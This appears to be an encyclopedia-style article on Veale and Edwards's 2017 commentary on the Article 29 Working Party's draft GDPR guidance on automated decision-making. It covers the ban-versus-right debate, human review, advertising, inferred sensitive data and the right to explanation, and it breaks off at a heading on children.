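# Veale and Edwards on the Article 29 Working Party's guidance on automated decision-making

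## Article 22 and the draft guidance of October 2017

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions about people. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the member states' data protection authorities, published draft guidance on how it interpreted Article 22. A month later Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, set out what the draft had made clear, where it had surprised them and what it left open. Michael Veale was then at University College London and Lilian Edwards at the University of Strathclyde.

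### The rule and its exceptions

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) describe a standard case in which someone applies for a loan online, an algorithm decides, and the answer goes out without any meaningful human input. The four paragraphs of Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, cover such decisions.

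Article 22(1) gives the data subject, meaning the person whom the data concern, "the right not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The rule includes profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. The rule's scope depends heavily on the words "solely" and "similarly", and the next section covers the regulators' tests for both.

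Paragraph 2 lifts the rule in three cases: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and also lays down safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The GDPR ordinarily gives a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, six legal grounds to choose from. One is the controller's own "legitimate interests", which it must balance against the interests of the people concerned. Article 22 does not include that ground, and this caused much of the dispute over the draft.

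Where the controller relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires it to protect the person's rights and interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their view, and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises, because that law must itself provide the protection.

Paragraph 4 sets stricter rules for special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, politics or sexuality. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. An insurer therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone to let an algorithm refuse customers because of their medical records.

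### From a French law to the GDPR

Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the idea behind Article 22 to the French data protection law of 1978, which followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government scheme to combine the state's data on its citizens under a single identifier. The government's bill would have forbidden fully automated decisions in courts and public administration. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations and, for the courts, also banned systems that only supported a decision. France had few such systems at the time, but the legislators had in mind "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

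The EU took up the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and under Article 15 they had to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, read this as less than a direct prohibition. A state could comply by giving people a right and leaving them to use it, as Norway did, in which case the automated decisions would go ahead until somebody objected. It could also go further and ban them, as Belgium did.

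Hardly anyone used Article 15 in either form. Edwards and Veale (2018) recall in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that even lawyers paid it little attention and that it almost never reached a court. Bygrave had early on traced this to the right's four conditions, all of which had to be met. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal or significant effects, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and the data had to be used to evaluate the person's character or conduct. He compared the right to a "house of cards" because it failed if any one condition was not met.

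The GDPR's drafters kept the core of Article 15 of the 1995 Directive but added an exception for explicit consent and a limit on the use of special category data. They also raised the minimum safeguards. Article 22(3) gives someone whose contract application is decided by machine the right to human intervention even if the request is granted, whereas the Directive required no special safeguards in that case. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, concluded that the new article was stronger on its face but doubted that it would change much in practice. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, national legislators could no longer choose between a ban and a right to object, so Article 22 needed a single interpretation.

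### The regulators and the paper

The GDPR consists of binding articles preceded by recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that help readers interpret the articles. Edwards and Veale describe recitals as usually "helpful rather than binding", but add that lawyers dispute even this and that practice differs between states. The distinction matters for Article 22 because Recital 71 contains things that the article lacks, including an explanation of the decision.

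The Working Party, named after the article of the 1995 Directive that created it, brought together the national data protection authorities. Its guidance was, in Edwards and Veale's phrase, "authoritative but not binding", so a court could disagree with it. But the same authorities would soon enforce the GDPR, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and a company that ignored their interpretation took a considerable risk. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in May 2018.

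The regulators adopted the draft on 3 October 2017 and released it on 17 October, according to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*. They took comments until 28 November and adopted a revised, final version on 6 February 2018. Veale and Edwards posted their paper on 17 November, during the comment period. *Computer Law & Security Review* published it online on 10 January 2018 and in print on 1 April, after the final version had replaced the draft it discussed. The draft's reading list includes an earlier paper by the two, *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which argues that the search for a "right to an explanation" in the GDPR might prove a distraction.

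Their thesis about the draft has two halves. On some matters where the GDPR is thin, such as bias, advertising and effects on groups, Veale and Edwards thought that the regulators at times seemed to be making or extending rules when their job was to interpret them. Where a recital and an article pull in different directions, on the other hand, the regulators seemed to feel "less mandated to adjudicate". They were bold where the text left room and cautious where it contradicted itself. (The account of the paper given here rests on its abstract, on the two researchers' other writings and on works that cite it.)

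### A ban or a right to object

In its draft, the Working Party took the position that Article 22(1) acts as a prohibition, a question left over from 1995. The controller must therefore fit within one of the three exceptions before it starts, even if the data subject does not object.

If Article 22 is a ban, an online lender that meets none of the three exceptions breaks the law each time its algorithm refuses somebody, whether or not anyone complains. If it is a right to object, the lender can use the algorithm and must provide a human review only to those who ask for one. Djeffal points out that controllers face a much lower risk of enforcement when it depends on individuals taking action, and that some controllers might break the law in the hope that nobody will.

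The draft gave almost no reasoning on the point, which annoyed its critics nearly as much as the conclusion. Jisc's *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017), the response of a body that provides digital services to British universities, opposed the ban outright. Jisc argued that Article 22 starts with the same words as the other individual rights in the GDPR, "The data subject shall have the right", and so, like them, should be a right that people can choose to exercise. Jisc added that all the legal commentators it knew of read the article this way. That claim was too sweeping, since Belgium had enacted a ban under the old Directive, and a law-firm blog post of the same autumn, Privacy World's *WP 29 Publishes Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling WP251* (2017), described such decisions as "already prohibited". But Meyer, in *Did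 the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, quoted a London lawyer who thought that the UK's own regulator had treated Article 22 as a right for individuals to exercise. Meyer asked the Working Party several times for a response and got none.

Others made the textual case in more detail. Eduardo Ustaran and Victoria Hordern, in Hogan Lovells' *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, pointed out that the legislators wrote in Article 9 that the processing of special category data "shall be prohibited", so they could have written an explicit ban in Article 22 but did not. Article 22 also appears in the chapter on individual rights, not with the duties of controllers. The European Commission's first proposal, in January 2012, had included a sentence allowing a person to be subject to such a measure "only if" one of the listed grounds applied, but the final text omits it.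 The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank funded by a law firm and 56 large companies, added an argument from Article 12(2), which obliges controllers to help people exercise their rights under Articles 15 to 22. It asked what right people would have to exercise if Article 22(1) were a ban.

The drafting history is the best of these points, though it gives some support to both readings. The 2012 proposal used both "right" and "only if", so the Commission evidently saw no contradiction between granting a right and prohibiting automated decisions by default. The word "right" therefore proves little by itself, but the deletion of "only if" is harder to explain away.

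Jisc also cited the regulators' earlier position against them. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Advice paper on essential elements of a definition and a provision* (2013), written while the EU was negotiating the GDPR, the regulators had asked for people to be able to refuse a decision based on a profile or to have a human reconsider it. Jisc took this to mean review after the event and urged the regulators to return to it. But in the same paper the regulators also backed the Commission's list of legal grounds, the list attached to "only if", and Jisc did not quote that part.

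Critics also raised practical objections. Controllers unable to rely on legitimate interests would rely more on consent, which the GDPR's drafters had hoped to see less of. Jisc expected them to claim consent or contractual necessity where neither was appropriate, for instance in employment and online advertising. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warned of "consent fatigue" and noted that a bank cannot realistically ask money launderers to consent to screening. Jisc gave the example of network defence, where automated systems block hostile internet and email addresses within seconds, while skilled staff may need hours. Such addresses count as personal data, and the blocking is meant to harm the attacker, so Jisc concluded that the draft made these systems unlawful. This seems overstated, since the Centre, which sided with Jisc, listed network security among the decisions that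 do not normally have a legal or similarly significant effect, and those fall outside Article 22.

A second example from Jisc is more persuasive. Universities use software that detects when a student is falling behind and sends a reminder or a reading list. A cautious university, unsure whether such messages count as significant, might have a tutor check each one, and students had told Jisc they feared that this would influence their marks. Human review would give the student less privacy. However, the vague threshold causes this problem as much as the ban does, and a clearer threshold would solve it.

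The Article 29 Working Party kept its position in the final version of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, repeating that Article 22(1) is a general prohibition that applies whether or not the data subject does anything. This time it gave reasons. One was that a ban protects people automatically. On this question the Working Party was also willing to use a recital to settle the meaning of an article. Under Recital 71, automated decisions "should be allowed where" a law, a contract or explicit consent provides for them, which implies that otherwise they are not allowed.

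An annex responds to the textual objections. The regulators wrote that the chapter on individual rights also contains duties that controllers must fulfil unasked, such as the duty in Articles 13 and 14 to inform people. Article 12(2) still applies to Article 22, they argued, because people can exercise the rights in Article 22(3) to human intervention and to contest the decision. They added that the section heading, "Right to object and automated individual decision-making", suggests two separate things. (The change of wording from the 1995 law, *Directive 95/46/EC*, gives this argument some support, because Article 15 of that law was headed "The data subject's right to object".) They also noted that Article 22 lacks the explicit duty in Article 21 to tell people that they may object.

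The two remaining arguments, which concern the exceptions, are the strongest. If Article 22(1) were a right to object, an exception for explicit consent would make little sense, because nobody both consents and objects to the same processing. The contract and consent exceptions would also have no effect, because an objection would lead to human intervention, which Article 22(3) already guarantees when either exception applies.

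The Centre for Information Policy Leadership had proposed a solution to this problem in its comments. On its reading, people could normally refuse an automated decision in advance, but where an exception applied, they could only have it reviewed afterwards. This would give the exceptions a function, but it relies on a distinction between before and after that the article does not contain. The regulators' reading needs no such addition, which is a good reason to prefer it, even though they never explained why "only if" had disappeared or why the word "prohibited" was missing.

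The Working Party kept the ban but softened its effect. In the draft, it had stressed that "necessary" for a contract has a narrow meaning. The final version adds an example in which an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need an automated first sift, which the contract exception may cover. The think tank had used much the same example to argue against a ban.

The guidance did not bind the courts, so it settled only how the regulators would read Article 22. Edwards and Veale did not adopt the new vocabulary. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, an article for a computer security magazine, they called Article 22 "merely a right to stop processing", which a controller can satisfy by having a person review a contested decision. This view is close to Jisc's, but they did not defend it there against the regulators' reading. They were interested instead in how few systems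 Article 22 would cover under either reading.

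## What surprised them: human review, advertising, groups and inferred data

Article 22 covers a decision only if it is based "solely" on automated processing and its effect is serious enough. If any human involvement counted, a company could avoid the article by having somebody click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party's draft guidance ruled this out, using tests that do not appear in Article 22. Veale and Edwards listed human involvement and the inference of sensitive data among the "less-trodden areas" that the regulators had addressed.

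### Human review

Under the draft, a decision falls outside Article 22 if the machine in effect makes a recommendation and a person reviews it, weighs other factors and then decides. Article 22 still covers the decision if someone routinely applies the machine's profiles without actually influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider "all the available input and output data".

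Most of the systems that worry people fall between these two cases. As Edwards and Veale observed, systems for credit scoring, employment or criminal justice are rarely fully automated, although the human's part is often nominal. A literal reading of "solely" would exempt nearly all of them. The draft's reading includes those in which the human's part is nominal, but someone has to identify them. Edwards and Veale thought the amount of human input required remained "unclear and untested" even with the guidance.

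Privacy International, a London campaign group, backed the rule against fabricated human involvement in its *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines* (2017) but wanted more detail. It was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when they have correct information that contradicts it. Its example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A judge formally makes the decision, but the score can determine it if the judge relies on the score alone or hasn't been warned of its flaws.

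Privacy International also thought that the data test was both too strict and too weak. Nobody can look through all the inputs of a large machine-learning system, and doing so would not prove that the person had thought about the case. In February 2018 the Working Party changed the phrase to "all the relevant data", which addresses the first complaint. It did not adopt the group's alternative, that reviewers should be able to tell whether a profile is accurate, fair and free of discrimination. That would have required reviewers with technical training and models that people can interpret. The final guidance also does not address the group's question about whether a model that nobody can interpret always falls under Article 22, since no human could contribute meaningfully to its decisions.

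### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, credit Veale and Edwards with noticing that, under the draft's test, a system that people expect to outperform humans must always count as solely automated, even if its reviewer is competent and conscientious. They write that if the reviewer regularly disagreed with such a system, the disagreement would be "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful".

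An invented example shows why. A lender's model and its human reviewer each judge the same 100 loan applications, yes or no. The model is right in 90 cases and the reviewer in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2. In the 26 cases where they disagree, the model is right in 18 and the reviewer in 8. A reviewer who overrules the model at every disagreement lowers the lender's accuracy from 90 to 80 percent, and one who overrules it in a random half of them lowers it to 85. The reviewer can avoid lowering accuracy only by never overruling the model, but then has no influence on the result, and the decision is solely automated.

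Reviewers can often tell the 8 cases from the 18, though the example assumes they cannot. For instance, an applicant may have sent a letter explaining an old debt, and the model never processed it. If the reviewer overrules the model only when they have such information, and this corrects 4 of the 8 cases without spoiling any of the 18, accuracy rises to 94 percent. "Always" is therefore too strong, because people can still improve on the results of a model that is better than them on average. In the draft's own example of genuine review, a person takes account of "other factors". Veale and colleagues treat the problem as a reason to design systems in which people can add to the machine's results.

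But the objection holds where the reviewer sees exactly what the model sees. Oddly, a lender with a mediocre model and an active reviewer then stays outside Article 22, while a lender with an excellent model needs one of the three exceptions. Veale and colleagues point out that the human review of a contested decision also needs meaningful human input, or else people could contest its outcome on the same ground. The reviewer of a contested decision is in a better position, because both versions of the guidance require a thorough assessment that includes any additional information from the person concerned.

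Regulators also need some way to check whether the human input is real. Privacy International cites Veale and Edwards for the proposal that controllers should examine this in the data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The assessment suits this purpose well because a controller that makes significant decisions from systematic and extensive profiling must write one whether or not a human takes part. The Working Party had noted in its draft that the relevant provision, Article 35(3)(a), refers to decisions "based on" automated processing and omits "solely".

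The draft's chapter on impact assessments did not ask controllers to record human involvement. The final version asks them to note how far people take part in the decision and at what stage. This matches the paper's proposal, but the paper may not have caused the change. Privacy International had also pressed for this during the consultation, and the regulators did not say where they got the idea. Their final reading list does not include the paper.

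The new duty is also modest, because the controller describes its own practice in a document that the guidance does not require it to show to the people affected. French law goes further for decisions by public authorities, which must tell people on request how much an algorithm contributed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on the EU's later law on artificial intelligence, still describes the level of human involvement required under Article 22 as unclear. It also says that proving to an outsider that a human really made the decision is "almost impossible".

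### Significant effects and advertising

The second condition of Article 22 is that the decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Legal effects caused little difficulty. The draft's examples included the loss of child benefit, refusal of entry at a border and disconnection of a mobile phone for an unpaid bill. The draft set a low threshold for other effects, which had to be "more than trivial" and capable of significantly influencing a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. Because Recital 71 mentions online credit applications, the Working Party concluded that Article 22 covered credit decisions as different as a mortgage, a television bought on credit and the two-hour hire of a city bike.

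The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which had opposed the ban, asked the regulators to confine the article to "truly impactful" decisions. The regulators moved in that direction in the final version. They wrote that only "serious impactful effects" count, dropped the examples of the bike and the television, and listed weightier matters: eligibility for credit, access to health services, employment and education. They also required effects to be similar in significance to legal effects. However, they kept the wording about behaviour and choices, which matters most for advertising because advertising exists to influence both.

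The Working Party accepted in the draft that most targeted advertising has no significant effect. Its example was an advert for a mainstream online fashion shop, aimed at "women in the Brussels region". But it thought some adverts might have a significant effect, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the people targeted expect and want, how the advert reaches them and what vulnerabilities they have. For instance, somebody in financial difficulties who regularly sees adverts for online gambling may sign up and fall further into debt.

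An advert that significantly affects someone would have to fit one of the three exceptions to the ban. Showing somebody an advert is hardly ever necessary for a contract with them, and few laws would authorise it, so in practice the advertiser would need explicit consent. Advertisers have much more freedom when an advert's effect is not significant, although people can always object to direct marketing and to the profiling behind it.

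According to Edwards and Veale, Mendoza and Bygrave had reached the opposite conclusion, that advertising decisions can never be significant. Edwards and Veale themselves asked whether sending an advert is a "decision" at all, since it binds nobody, the recipient can ignore it, and it is often hard to say what follows from it. Veale and colleagues add that it is unclear whether such a decision would take place when the system is designed or each time it selects what to display. The regulators did not discuss these questions. They assumed in the draft that online advertising involves automated decisions, and in the final version they wrote of "the decision to present targeted advertising".

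The argument that people can ignore adverts does not apply to adverts they never receive. Privacy International cited a 2015 study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google's system showed an advert for high-income jobs to men much more often than to women. This makes "never" hard to defend, at least for job, housing or credit adverts.

Privacy International criticised the draft from the opposite side. It considered the Brussels example unrepresentative, because Facebook's tools let advertisers combine behaviour, demographics and location to narrow an audience to a single person. It also cited an experiment that reached 3.5 million people, in which matching adverts to people's psychological traits changed how often they clicked and bought. It asked who decides which people are vulnerable, since a gambler in debt clearly is, but the answer is less clear for women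 who worry about their appearance and receive adverts for diets and plastic surgery. The group wanted controllers to bear the burden of proving that their profiling had no significant effect, instead of individuals having to prove that it did.

The final version keeps the structure but changes the details, making the guidance stricter in one respect and more lenient in another. The regulators added tracking across websites, devices and services as a sign of intrusive profiling. Their example of a fashion advert now targets women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are probably interested in fashion and certain clothes. This advert is closer to real practice and more finely targeted than the earlier one, but the regulators still conclude that such an advert usually has no significant effect.

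High-interest loans replaced gambling in the other example, and the person is now someone "known or likely to be" in financial difficulties. The factor on vulnerability changed in the same way. In the draft the vulnerability of the audience counted, whereas in the final version it is the use of knowledge about that vulnerability. The new wording describes exploitation more precisely and gives advertisers a clearer idea of what to avoid. It also gives less protection to a person in debt whom an advertiser harms without knowing about the debt. Neither version ranks the four factors or says how many must be present, and an advertiser has to judge all this before the campaign starts. (Advertising to children, which the regulators treated more strictly, belongs to the next section.)

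### Groups and bias

Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but profiling works by comparing a person with others. The Working Party's draft gave the hypothetical example of a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit because of the behaviour of other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores, not because of the customer's own repayment record. The Working Party concluded that other people's actions can trigger a significant effect, and it kept the example in the February 2018 version. It also kept a companion example in which similar data help somebody without a conventional credit history get a loan. However, it dropped a sentence saying that significant effects "may be positive or negative", which made it less clear whether a favourable decision counts as a significant effect.

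In the card example, one person suffers an identifiable loss, and Article 22 can deal with that. Edwards and Veale had a harder case in mind, in which no individual loses much but the effects add up. They cite Latanya Sweeney, who found adverts offering help with criminal arrests appearing alongside "black-sounding" names. One such advert may do little to one person's life, but the cumulative effect on a whole group is more worrying, particularly if systems that select people for police stops or airport screening use the same associations. Edwards and Veale therefore ask whether a decision must be significant to the individual or to society as a whole.

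The guidance does not address small losses spread across many people. The regulators did recognise that processing with little impact on most people may seriously affect minorities or vulnerable adults, but this concerns people whom a given advert or price affects more than others. When many people each lose a little, each separate complaint still concerns only a small loss, and many people would not know they had grounds to complain. Edwards and Veale note that a biased pattern may become visible only when somebody looks at all users together, and that EU countries made little provision for class actions.

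A controller can look at all its users together, and the regulators' draft advice on doing so went well beyond the text of Article 22. They wrote that controllers should frequently check their data sets for bias and deal with any prejudicial elements, including over-reliance on correlations. Controllers should continue these checks while the system is in use and feed the results back into its design. The minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) don't include such checks, but Recital 71 supports them by recommending appropriate statistical procedures and steps to correct inaccuracies. Veale and colleagues remark that data protection law "is not an anti-discrimination law", which helps explain why the regulators seemed to be making a rule.

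The rule was useful because repeated testing can find patterns that individual complaints would miss. But the main text of the guidance calls for measures against discrimination based on special category data, which doesn't include sex or age, although British equality law protects both. A check limited to those categories would miss the job advert shown mostly to men. An annex of good practice is broader and covers discrimination based on special categories "or otherwise". Privacy International also wondered how a company could avoid relying too much on correlations when machine learning uses them to classify people.

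The Working Party kept the demand for regular checks in the final version and strengthened the annex. It suggested that where decisions have a high impact, controllers should give independent auditors all the information they need about how the system works, and buyers of other companies' algorithms should obtain contractual assurances of testing. But it also limited the annex to solely automated decisions under Article 22, whereas the draft had suggested these safeguards for profiling in general.

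### Inferred data

A company may work out a person's health or religion without asking about it. The Working Party stated in the draft that the GDPR's stricter rules for special category data also cover data that a controller derives or infers by profiling. In its first example, a retailer might infer a customer's state of health from their food shopping combined with data on the quality and energy content of the food.

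Veale and colleagues cite Veale and Edwards for this point and explain its practical consequences. A controller cannot rely on its legitimate interests to process special category data, and will usually need explicit consent for the particular use. A retailer that collected shopping records on another legal ground probably never obtained that consent. If the retailer also lets a machine make significant decisions based on the inferred data, it must meet the conditions of Article 22(4).

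The second example was a study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who used the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. The regulators summarised it as predicting a man's sexual orientation correctly 88 percent of the time, a user's ethnic origin 95 percent and whether a user was Christian or Muslim 82 percent. This overstates the result, because the percentages measure how often the model could tell apart two people from different groups, such as one gay and one straight man, rather than the share of all users it would classify correctly. For ethnic origin, the model only distinguished African Americans from white Americans. The regulators repeated the figures unchanged in the final version. Their legal point still holds, since a company can treat people differently based on a guess, but the example makes such guesses look more reliable than they are.

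In the draft, the main duty specific to inferred traits was to tell people about them. The final version requires the controller to make sure that the inference is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, identify a lawful basis for processing special category data, and inform the person. These instructions are clearer for a company that sets out to predict its customers' health or religion.

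Many companies infer special category data without meaning to. Veale and Edwards describe models that rely on latent characteristics, which are unnamed patterns that software constructs from the data. One common technique condenses hundreds of columns of data into a few composite ones. In a hypothetical case, a supermarket wants only to predict who will respond to a discount. One of its composite columns might combine purchases of certain meats with a drop in daytime shopping during one month of the year. That column could closely track religion, even though the word "religion" appears nowhere in the system. Researchers have repeatedly found biases connected to special categories in models whose training data did not include those categories.

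A controller can fulfil the three duties in the final guidance only if it knows what it has inferred. The supermarket would need to know the religion of at least some customers to find out whether a composite correlates with religion, and Veale and colleagues point out that controllers seldom have such data. Collecting it for the test would require a legal ground for processing special category data. The researchers suggest visual tools for exploring suspicious clusters with partial information, and a shared register where organisations could record biases they have found in particular kinds of data. Neither version of the guidance settles whether a pattern that nobody has interpreted counts as inferred special category data. Much ordinary machine learning may need explicit consent if it does, whereas counting only the patterns a controller has recognised would give companies a reason not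 to investigate what their systems infer.

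## What stayed unclear: explanations and children

Veale and Edwards found that the draft guidance only partly clarified whether people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision and whether controllers may make such decisions about children. They found that it may also have introduced some new confusion on these questions. Recital 71 includes an explanation among the safeguards and says that such decisions should not concern a child. Article 22 mentions neither, so the regulators had to decide how much weight to give the recital.

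### A disputed right

The debate began with a short workshop paper. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They expected this to be hard for industry but also a chance for computer scientists to design algorithms that people can explain. The press took up the claim, which surprised some data protection lawyers.

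Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, answered that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". According to Edwards and Veale, part of their argument was that earlier drafts of the law suggest legislators deliberately left a right to explanation out of Article 22. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, took a middle position. They agreed that no single provision creates the right, but denied that it was "illusory" and pointed to Articles 13 to 15.

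Article 13 requires a controller that collects data from a person to tell them if it makes solely automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. Article 14 extends this duty to data obtained from someone else, and Article 15 lets people ask for the same information at any time. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The 1995 Directive had already entitled people to know the logic of automatic processing, though hardly anyone used that right.

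Much of the argument is about timing. When a lender collects people's data, it has not yet made a decision, so it can only tell them how its system works in general. A request under Article 15 usually comes later, when the lender could also explain the individual decision. Wachter and colleagues doubted that Article 15 requires this, because the word "envisaged" suggests the future. Edwards and Veale replied that Recital 63, which accompanies Article 15, refers simply to "consequences". They thought Article 15 was a more promising source of a right to an explanation than Article 22. They also thought it might cover partly automated decisions, because it requires the information "at least" for solely automated ones.

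Veale and Edwards were more sceptical about Recital 71, which they called "shaky foundations" for a right that should be the same across the EU. It seemed paradoxical to them that people would gain a right to an explanation in the very cases where they had lost the right to avoid the automated decision, for instance by consenting to it. This is less odd if Article 22(1) is a ban, as the regulators held, because the only lawful decisions to explain are then those made under the exceptions. The recital may also matter more for special category data, since Article 22(4) requires suitable safeguards without listing any. But anyone relying on Article 22(4) must know which data the system used, and may need an explanation to find out.

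The two sides often meant different things by "explanation". Edwards and Veale distinguish model-based explanations, which describe the system as a whole, from subject-based explanations, which show how it reached a decision from one person's own facts. A bank gives a model-based explanation if it lists the factors in its credit score and roughly how much each counts. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a subject-based example, in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and that it would have agreed at £45,000. The applicant learns what to dispute or change, and the bank does not have to reveal how its algorithm works.

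### The draft and the refused loan

In its draft, the Article 29 Working Party supported both sides. It read Article 15 as providing "a more general form of oversight", which does not entitle people to have the individual decision about them explained. It added that the controller should already have provided the Article 15 information under Article 13, normally before any decision. On this view, people get only a model-based explanation.

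In its passage on safeguards, however, the Working Party repeated Recital 71's reference to an explanation. It also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". Applicants cannot fully understand why they were refused from a description that would be the same for everyone. A footnote also suggests that people should receive an explanation specific to their case. It quotes a draft report by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind an international data protection treaty. The report said people should be entitled to know the logic that led to a "yes" or "no" in credit scoring.

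In the draft's main example, a lender rejects a loan application because of a credit score. The lender must be able to explain the score and the reasons for it, even if a credit reference agency calculated it. The lender tells the applicant that scoring helps it lend fairly and responsibly, and lists the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it is relevant. This information may include details from the application form, the applicant's record with previous accounts, including any arrears, and public records of fraud or insolvency. The lender also says that it regularly tests its methods for fairness, and gives a contact for anyone who wants it to reconsider.

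The applicant would learn from this what kinds of information counted and whom to write to. They would not necessarily learn which item counted against them, how close they came to approval or what would have changed the result. The draft also gave people access to the data used in their profile, so the applicant might discover that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment. They could have the record corrected, but still would not know whether the error had affected the decision.

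Privacy International objected to this in its comments. It accepted general information in the notices that controllers send in advance, but argued that people mostly use the right of access after a decision, to seek redress. Without an explanation at that stage, a refused applicant would have to "blindly trust" that the lender was reconsidering the case fairly. The group wanted subject-based explanations, which would tell people why they got one outcome and not another, and what would have had to be different, either in their circumstances or in the system.

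### The wording of February 2018

In the final version, the Article 29 Working Party removed the phrase about general oversight but still concluded that Article 15(1)(h) concerns the envisaged consequences of the processing, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". It said that controllers should provide general information, notably the factors they take into account and the weight of each "on an aggregate level", and that this would also help people challenge a decision.

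Yet the regulators also raised the standard for information about the logic involved. This information had to be meaningful to the person in the draft, but comprehensive enough for them "to understand the reasons for the decision" in the final version. The regulators did not change the loan example, which shows how a controller might meet this standard.

A model-based explanation that gives aggregate weights can also explain an individual decision. A hypothetical lender gives 30 points for an income above £30,000, 30 for a record without missed payments and 20 for three years at the same address, and lends to anyone with at least 60. An applicant who has the income and the address but once missed a payment gets 50. If she knows the weights, she can work out that she was refused the loan because of the missed payment.

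In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others. A missed payment might count heavily against people with a short credit history and hardly at all against everyone else. Its average weight would then be small even if it decided one applicant's case, and an accurate list of average weights could mislead her about the reason for the decision. Aggregate information therefore meets the regulators' own standard when the system is a simple scorecard, but may not when it is one of the complex systems that prompted the debate.

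The French rules for public authorities go further here too, by also letting people request an algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting "applied to the situation of the person concerned". Edwards and Veale took this to mean a subject-based explanation.

A small change by the regulators added to the uncertainty. Both versions of the guidance require the controller to give people a simple way "to exercise these rights". In the draft, this sentence followed the three rights in Article 22(3), which do not include an explanation, but in the final version it follows the quotation from Recital 71, which mentions one. A reader could conclude that controllers must now provide explanations on request, though the regulators never said so.

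Wachter and colleagues updated their paper on counterfactual explanations after the final guidance appeared. They called the guidance "very ambiguous" but thought it supported their view that no such duty exists. They noted that the regulators mentioned the explanation without describing its scope or purpose, kept it apart from the binding safeguards and left it out of their suggestions for good practice. Their argument is convincing for Article 15, where the regulators explicitly rejected individual explanations. It is weaker for Article 22(3), whose list of safeguards begins with "at least" and so leaves room for others. The final guidance did not settle that point. In June, contributors to SCL (2018), a British association for technology law, sided with those who find a right to explanation in the GDPR, and argued that everyone had neglected the controller's wider duty of accountability.

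The Working Party was firmer about trade secrets. Recital 63 protects them against access requests, and in its draft the Working Party accepted that they might prevail "under rare circumstances". In the final version it removed this concession and wrote that controllers cannot use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse information.

### The transparency fallacy

Even a clear right to an explanation might have helped few people. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that such a right has solved a problem when nothing has improved. They compared it with consent to privacy policies. People rarely read these policies and cannot negotiate them, and consent, once a protection, has become a formality for approving whatever the controller does.

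One of their reasons is the burden on individuals. Requesting access to one's data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders do it effectively, and Edwards and Veale expected even fewer people to ask for explanations. Another reason is that a single explanation seldom exposes a bias that shows only across all users. Explanations also come after the harm. Edwards and Veale give the example of the Google Spain case, in which a man got Google to remove a link to an old report of a debt he had long since repaid. He apparently never cared why the search engine had ranked it so high.

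The controller's interests are a further problem. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a bank has no incentive to reveal how its system really works if it expects a rejected customer to use the explanation against it. Methods that explain a complex model after the event usually allow several explanations of the same decision, and the bank can choose the one that suits it. In the example with the two incomes, the bank might mention the £15,000 income gap when a small change in some more embarrassing factor would also have secured the loan.

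Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation may well help somebody overturn a machine's refusal of credit, but they objected to relying on explanations as the main remedy. They preferred measures that do not depend on each person's effort, such as impact assessments before a system goes into use. They also pointed to Article 80(2) of the GDPR, which permits member states to let independent organisations pursue a controller without a request from an affected person. The British government was unwilling to adopt this option.

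### Children

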